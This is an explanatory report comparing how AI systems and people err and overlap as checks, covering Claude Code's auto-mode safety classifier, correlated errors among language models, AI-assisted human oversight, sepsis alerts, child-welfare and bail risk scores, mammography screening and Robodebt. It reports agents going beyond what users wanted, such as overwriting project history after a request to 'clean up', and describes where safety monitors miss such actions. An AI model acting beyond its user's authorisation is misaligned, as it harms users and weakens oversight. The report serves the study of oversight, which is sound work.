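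If either check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.09. The testers' low detection rate limited their contribution much more than this correlation did. Even if the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, raising the combined rate to only 90.5%.

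The comparison leaves out some of what a person can contribute. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose and less reason to know what a command might destroy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An attentive user could catch such errors because they know what they meant.

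The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, so it did not test whether people or the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar danger. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for either in this experiment. In the earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it probably did not achieve its high detection rate by blocking almost everything. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

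### What load does to AI

When a fraud model scores each payment separately, the score depends only on that payment's features, so it is not affected by how many payments the model has already scored. Language models can also process each case separately, but they often work through a long conversation or file, where the amount of text can affect their accuracy.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested how text length affects a model's ability to find one relevant fact. The question shared few words with the fact, so the model could not find the answer by matching words. For example, it might have to infer that someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of the other models scored less than half as high at that length as they did on short texts. GPT-4o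 is well behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are evidence that length can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it matters now.

Extra text can also mislead a model. The classifier in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. When Anthropic included these, the classifier did worse on the test of excessive actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and that leaving out the agent's own account keeps it from influencing the verdict as much. Removing the user's messages too gave the fewest misses, but without that context the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

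Limited computing time can produce a similar trade-off. To save computation, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons carefully only about the actions it flagged. The quick stage missed 6.6% of real excessive actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. After the careful stage, the classifier missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. The extra reasoning removed most of the false alarms but let more of the excessive actions through, and it could not catch those the quick stage had already passed.

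Models lose accuracy differently from people. In Mackworth's test, people lost accuracy over time, mostly in the first half hour, although each movement of the pointer was as simple as the last. GPT-4o lost accuracy as the text grew, regardless of how long it had been running. A person needs a break to recover, while a model can recover at once if it receives the next case in a new, short input. This works for separate payments but less well for a fraud spread over months of small transfers, because shortening the record may remove the pattern that reveals the fraud.

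## Measurements of how errors repeat and overlap

The common view is that AI errors are systematic and human errors are distributed. Researchers have tested this by giving one AI the same case many times to see whether it repeats its mistake, or by giving one case to several judges to see whether they all get it wrong. The two tests can give different results, because an AI whose answers vary from run to run may still share most of its errors with other AIs.

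### Whether one AI repeats its own mistakes

A fraud model that scores payments by a fixed calculation repeats every mistake exactly, but a language model's output is often partly random, so two runs on the same payment can end in different verdicts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this variation by giving models each question at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which stays the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs, and calculated variance's share of the total. A share of 0 means that a model makes the same mistakes in every run, and a share near 1 means that nearly all of its error changes from run to run.

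Suppose that two language models judge the same ten frauds and each misses 10% on average.

| Pattern of misses | Variance share of error | Missed by a majority vote of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the same fraud in every run | 0% | 10% |
| Misses each fraud in one run out of ten, at random | 90% | 2.8% |

Running the second model again is a useful check, but running the first one again is a waste of money.

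The models in the study included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks covered science, programming and AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions tend to take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were still less consistent than the shorter ones, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear.

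Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action such as a payment and try again.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing the wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they saw no sign that training had rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing. This happens when a fraud model learns from records that count undiscovered scams as legitimate payments, so their results give a bank little reassurance about those scams.

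### Does reasoning scatter errors or concentrate them?

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Qwen3 models have two modes, with and without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. He collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two sizes of model on five sets of problems). On four-option science questions, for example, the smaller model's rate rose from 65% to 77%. The result also held in all nine usable comparisons that included only problems the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

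The two findings are compatible because they describe different kinds of variation. Hägele and colleagues count a switch between a right answer and a wrong one as inconsistency, while Althoubi looks only at the wrong answers. Both measures can rise at once, as in this invented example of eight runs on one problem:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that two wrong answers match | Variance share of squared error |
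|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0 | Four different ones, twice each | 14% | 38% |
| With reasoning | 4 | The same one four times | 100% | 50% |

With reasoning, the model in the example is right more often and less predictable, but it has only one way of being wrong.

Althoubi switches reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compare long and short reasoning in models that always reason. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Their main result therefore applies to questions and runs that happen to produce long reasoning, and doesn't imply that a larger budget makes errors less consistent.

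Concentrated errors should make voting among several runs less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems for a vote to fix. The share of problems that Althoubi's models got right in fewer than half of the runs fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, voting among eight answers achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, both with and without reasoning. When votes were weighted by various signs of confidence, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

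A model can give the same answer in most runs and still be wrong. Ding found that when GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer to a hard science question in more than 80% of runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time (cited in Althoubi). The figure is approximate because Ding's data came from students who did not record the exact model version.

Neither study tests whether a model repeats its errors across similar cases, which matters more to a bank than whether it repeats them on one case. Suppose a language model misses each investment scam in half of its runs and almost never misses any other kind of fraud. Its errors would be inconsistent in the sense that Hägele and colleagues use, because its verdict on the same scam would change from run to run. They would still be systematic in the sense that matters to a fraud team, because nearly all the fraud it missed would be investment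 scams.

### Whether different models share mistakes

Using a second model from another company may not prevent repeated errors, because different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced matches 33% and 13% of the time. Some of the excess is unsurprising, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make certain wrong options tempting. But one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

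Models from the same company matched more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. This adjustment is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they coincide on 82% by chance. Two models with the same accuracy that coincide on 91% score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option.

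Joint failures can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors rises. If two models each miss 30% of frauds and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, about 13% of frauds get past both. If two better models each miss 10% and the correlation is 0.6, about 6% get past both. The better pair is safer, but adding its second model catches far fewer extra frauds.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice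 version of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The consequences can fall on the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. All the employers had the same job description, so some of those rejections were presumably right, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on a second model to rate them accurately.

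### Panels of models

These comparisons of wrong answers don't apply directly to fraud, where each case has only one possible wrong verdict. A count of joint failures is more useful there. Kohli provides one for the panel of nine language models that was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them.

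The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the joint errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

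Choosing models from different companies barely lowered the error correlation, which averaged 0.44 within model families and 0.39 between them. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation across the panel from 0.39 to 0.46, which fits Althoubi's result.

Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation can make so little difference. They tested 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used two kinds of simple classifier to convert each model's internal activity into a judgment of whether each claim was true.

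| Classifier | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims that both models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

The formula for joint misses divides the overlap into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation. In a fairer comparison, limited to families with more than one model, mixing families cut the part due to correlation from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points with the first classifier, while the part due to chance rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points. Individual pairs differed far more, with both models accepting anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. An organisation would therefore do better to measure joint misses for the pair it plans to use than to choose by brand.

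Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues detected some without them. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The method can't detect shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers.

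### People and models on the same safety questions

A person might be a better second check than another model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 items in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Many of the items resembled AI oversight work, such as judging whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters for each item. They chose datasets on which models still made many mistakes, so the results don't measure everyday accuracy.

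People working without help were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The reported figures determine how often each was right when the other was wrong:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items. Errors were more strongly correlated between two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), than between people and a model (0.41).

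Shi and colleagues then tried to capture this gain by giving raters AI assistance. In one version, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without marking a preferred one. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall human accuracy barely changed, to 61.7% with the first version and 64.5% with the second. With assistance, people became more accurate on items that the models got right, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong.

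With Sonnet's help, people corrected the model on about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%. A bank that tracked only its analysts' overall accuracy would see almost no change while losing nearly half of the corrections it employs them to make. People also recognised fewer dangerous plans for an agent as unsafe. On one set, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second.

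Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The second method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture Gemini filled in 96% of the answers itself.

The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the fall. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models had when they answered two of the datasets alone, so poor suggestions may explain some of the losses, including a drop of 26 percentage points on one set of factual questions.

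The other approach was to collect both answers and have software choose between them. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of assistance and measure of confidence, even the rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Two sources with different errors are of limited use when it is hard to tell which one is wrong, and the measures of confidence were weak guides to that. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and the AUROC for agreement among the three raters was only 0.64.

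### Fake evidence, and independence that comes from guessing

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found a larger difference between people and models. They gave 1,400 images of things like damaged goods and receipts, which customers often submit in disputes, to 136 members of the public and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two hundred images were genuine, and six image generators made the rest. Whether an image fooled one model correlated strongly with whether it fooled another (0.66 to 0.84), and much less with whether it fooled people (0.26 to 0.34).

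All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, while Tan and colleagues expected 9.9% if errors were independent. Much of the excess arose because some generators' fakes were harder to detect. The models caught nearly all the fakes from one generator and about 6% of those from another. Given their detection rates for each generator, all four would still have missed about 29% of the fakes if their errors had been independent within each generator's images. The overlap is a little like that of the separately written programs that failed on the same difficult inputs. A fifth model of the same kind would probably struggle with the same generators.

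People were right on 18.8% of images where most of the models were wrong, and the models were right on 10.4% where most people were wrong. That is some reason to add a person, but a low correlation between their errors can also come from guessing, which is useless as a second opinion. On the generator that the models found hardest, people identified 48.5% of the fakes but also called 35.8% of genuine images fake, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to suspect one of these fakes as a genuine photograph. The collection also had six fakes for every genuine image, whereas most photographs in real claims are presumably honest, so people's false alarms there could easily outnumber their corrections.

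Some of the human advantage came from contextual judgement. One fake showed burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, and all four models confidently called it real. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. People mentioned intuition or everyday experience in roughly a fifth of their written reasons, while the models almost never did.

### When combining people and models works

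In medical diagnosis, simple combinations of physicians' and AI models' answers have produced clear gains. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, all now old, also listed up to five diagnoses for each case. The models omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model omitted it, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55% to 65% of the time. When a model and a physician were both wrong, they gave the same first choice less often than two wrong models did.

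The researchers combined the lists by giving a diagnosis more points if it was near the top of a list and if its source had been more accurate on other cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model's results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

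Two features of the task help explain why this worked when the selection rules of Shi and colleagues did not. First, there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones accumulate, whereas all wrong answers are the same in a yes-or-no verdict on a payment. Second, the physicians gave their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, which kept their errors separate from the models' errors. Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper limit for clinical practice, because editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value.

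### Systematic and distributed errors as matters of degree

These measurements support a weaker form of the claim about AI. A fixed scoring model makes the same error every time it is given the same case. A language model repeats some of its errors, but others vary between runs, especially in long tasks, so running it again can help. Different language models often fail on the same cases, so replacing one with another removes fewer errors than the variety of companies and products suggests.

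The claim about people is harder to test because it requires comparing people with one another, not just with models. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on three sets of sentence problems. That corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same problems. But the answer key was the majority view of people, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct and gone undetected.

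Other evidence also shows that people share some errors. On distorted photographs, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with those of almost any model. Bail judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people called 51.3% of genuine receipts fake, but 27.5% of genuine photographs of defective products. They missed 43.1% of fake pictures of damaged electronics, but 29.1% of fake receipts. If an insurer sent every suspicious receipt to a second untrained person, it would often get the same wrong answer twice.

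The participants who rejected genuine receipts had usually looked closely. They cited creases, warping and uneven text as signs of AI, but these are normal in crumpled thermal paper. Tan and colleagues recommend training people to recognise ordinary imperfections instead of telling them to look harder. If the training works, it would correct the same mistake in many people at once.

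## Deployed systems: what records and field trials show

Records from deployed systems are direct evidence about shift and workload, because the population a system assesses can change without notice and staff must handle its alerts alongside other work. People's health or liberty can also depend on the results, which is not the case in most experiments. But the records are harder to interpret than an experiment, partly because acting on an alert can change the outcome. If a warning leads a nurse to treat an infection early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the warning will look like a false alarm. A doubtful warning will look correct if it leads a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers use to identify the illness. And once an organisation applies a system to everyone, it has no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

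### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

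Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Most of the flagged patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 did not, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing records and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Michigan's researchers used a stricter definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic replied, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is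 lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

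The pandemic brought a much faster shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. This was partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and would not have raised the number of alerts. The hospitals must also have had more patients whose records looked like sepsis.

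The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But the alerts added work when staff had the least time. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Staff noticed the shift from their workload before anyone had outcome data.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses decision trees and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running unseen in the background. The new version did better at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

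Two other evaluations hid the scores from staff, so the alerts could not affect treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained one at Mass General Brigham, a larger hospital group. The table counts each hospital visit once. The patients, thresholds and definitions of sepsis varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

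| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Second, adjusted locally | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | Second, unadjusted | 62% | 14.5% | 0.86 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second, trained locally | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |

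At the threshold in the bottom row, the new version would flag about 21% of visits, slightly more than the first version flagged at Michigan. It catches many more sepsis cases with a similar number of alerts, but a flagged patient is still unlikely to have sepsis.

Counting each visit once also makes the alerts look more reliable than they seem to staff, who may receive several about one patient. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction separately, the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The results differed partly because patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm. Patients with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week, and the visit count left out false alarms raised long before they developed sepsis. In the study of four health systems,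 Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. At Tufts, a similar simulation lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Muting alerts to reduce workload can therefore also cause missed cases.

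Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over five and a half months, but that period was short and included nothing like the pandemic's first wave. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses public records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

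The county later discovered that, because of a fault, some database queries had given the tool zeros instead of part of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done.

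Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes tended to support these choices. Among the investigated families in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But when a score was too high, workers showed little sign of noticing unless it was near the top of the scale.

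Besides the score, the workers had the content of the call and the county's data system, which still held the family's correct history. They had also done the job without a score before 2016, so they knew how to read these records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would have the same skill. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

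This is good evidence that people can correct a machine, but the fault was fairly easy to correct because it affected only the tool's copy of the facts and left the original records intact. Workers would have had a harder task if the records themselves had been wrong, or if the tool had given correct facts the wrong weight. Some of their apparent success may also be due to hindsight, because the recalculated scores used records that could change as a case developed, for example when an investigator identified a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

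### Later trials of child-welfare scores

The original tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction because a high score did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Epic's first model also predicted an event that was only loosely related to the harm.

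Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions in Allegheny before and after the county adopted the tool. Misses and false alarms both became less common for Black and White children. Workers also differed less from one another in how they treated the two groups, which suggests that the score reduced noise. Before the tool, workers never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, so they had little chance to improve through experience. However, the researchers measured errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is itself an official decision. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead a research programme on such tools.

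A randomised trial in Colorado had a comparison group and did not rely on official decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams of social workers see a similar score for a random set of families and tracked 4,681 children through hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six possible signs of maltreatment also improved, but the improvement was barely statistically significant.

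The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history and took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score led teams to talk more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done, but the trial did not test this directly, because it had no group in which the score alone determined which families were investigated.

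*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more direct effect in another trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because children in foster care were no longer living with the families that people had reported.

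Some teams make little use of risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in another Colorado county, where some teams had access to a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle and those that conflicted with their own view. They explained such conflicts by saying that the tool relied too much on the past and did not account for context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Dismissing every score that conflicts with their own view protects workers from the tool's errors but also prevents them from using it to correct their own.

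### Judges who receive risk scores

Models outperformed bail judges on past cases, but requiring judges in Kentucky to consider a risk score did not lead to the hoped-for combination of more releases and less crime. The requirement took effect in 2011 and applied when judges set bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

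A later study of Kentucky by Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the gap in detention between Black and White defendants grew after the change. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low or moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges' discretion can therefore add systematic error even when the score is the same.

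An override may also reflect important information that the formula lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this by estimating whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations, allowing for the unknown outcomes of people in jail. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than random overrides would have. The remaining 10% did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking but uninformative facts.

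This is close to the test Meehl demanded, a count of how often a clinician's exceptions turn out to be right. The results show that contextual judgement can improve on a formula, but few of these judges had the skill to do this. A court could use such results to give more discretion to judges whose overrides succeed, but it would need many decisions by each judge to distinguish skill from luck.

The judges also had a different task from the hotline workers in Allegheny, who could catch scores that contradicted the file. For an override of a correctly calculated score to help, a judge has to predict better than the formula does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers still know little about when overrides help.

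### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested having an AI system assess each mammogram first, send it to one or two radiologists depending on the estimated risk, and mark suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available count of missed cancers, though some are new cancers that no reader could have seen.

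The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group. These sizes and the published rates give the approximate number of cancers each method found.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
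| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. The results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the upper end is just within the trial's preset limit of a 20% increase. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save some lives, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI can greatly reduce the reading workload without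 a large increase in misses, and weaker evidence that it reduces misses.

The trial tested AI and radiologists working together, so the results don't show how accurate the AI would be alone. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Sorting the mammograms by risk also concentrated the cancers in the group that received two readings, which may have helped the radiologists, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

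### One wrong rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

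Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The rule spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the calculated overpayment is A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing. The same kind of error would occur for anyone with irregular work, which is common among people who need benefits for part of a year. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies by hand. After the government automated the process in 2016, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

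The scheme continued until November 2019, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described several reasons for the delay. The department expected people to disprove their debts, often with payslips from years earlier. It generally treated a failure to reply as confirmation that the averaged figure was correct. The scheme was also expected to produce large savings, and officials misled the ombudsman who investigated it in 2017.

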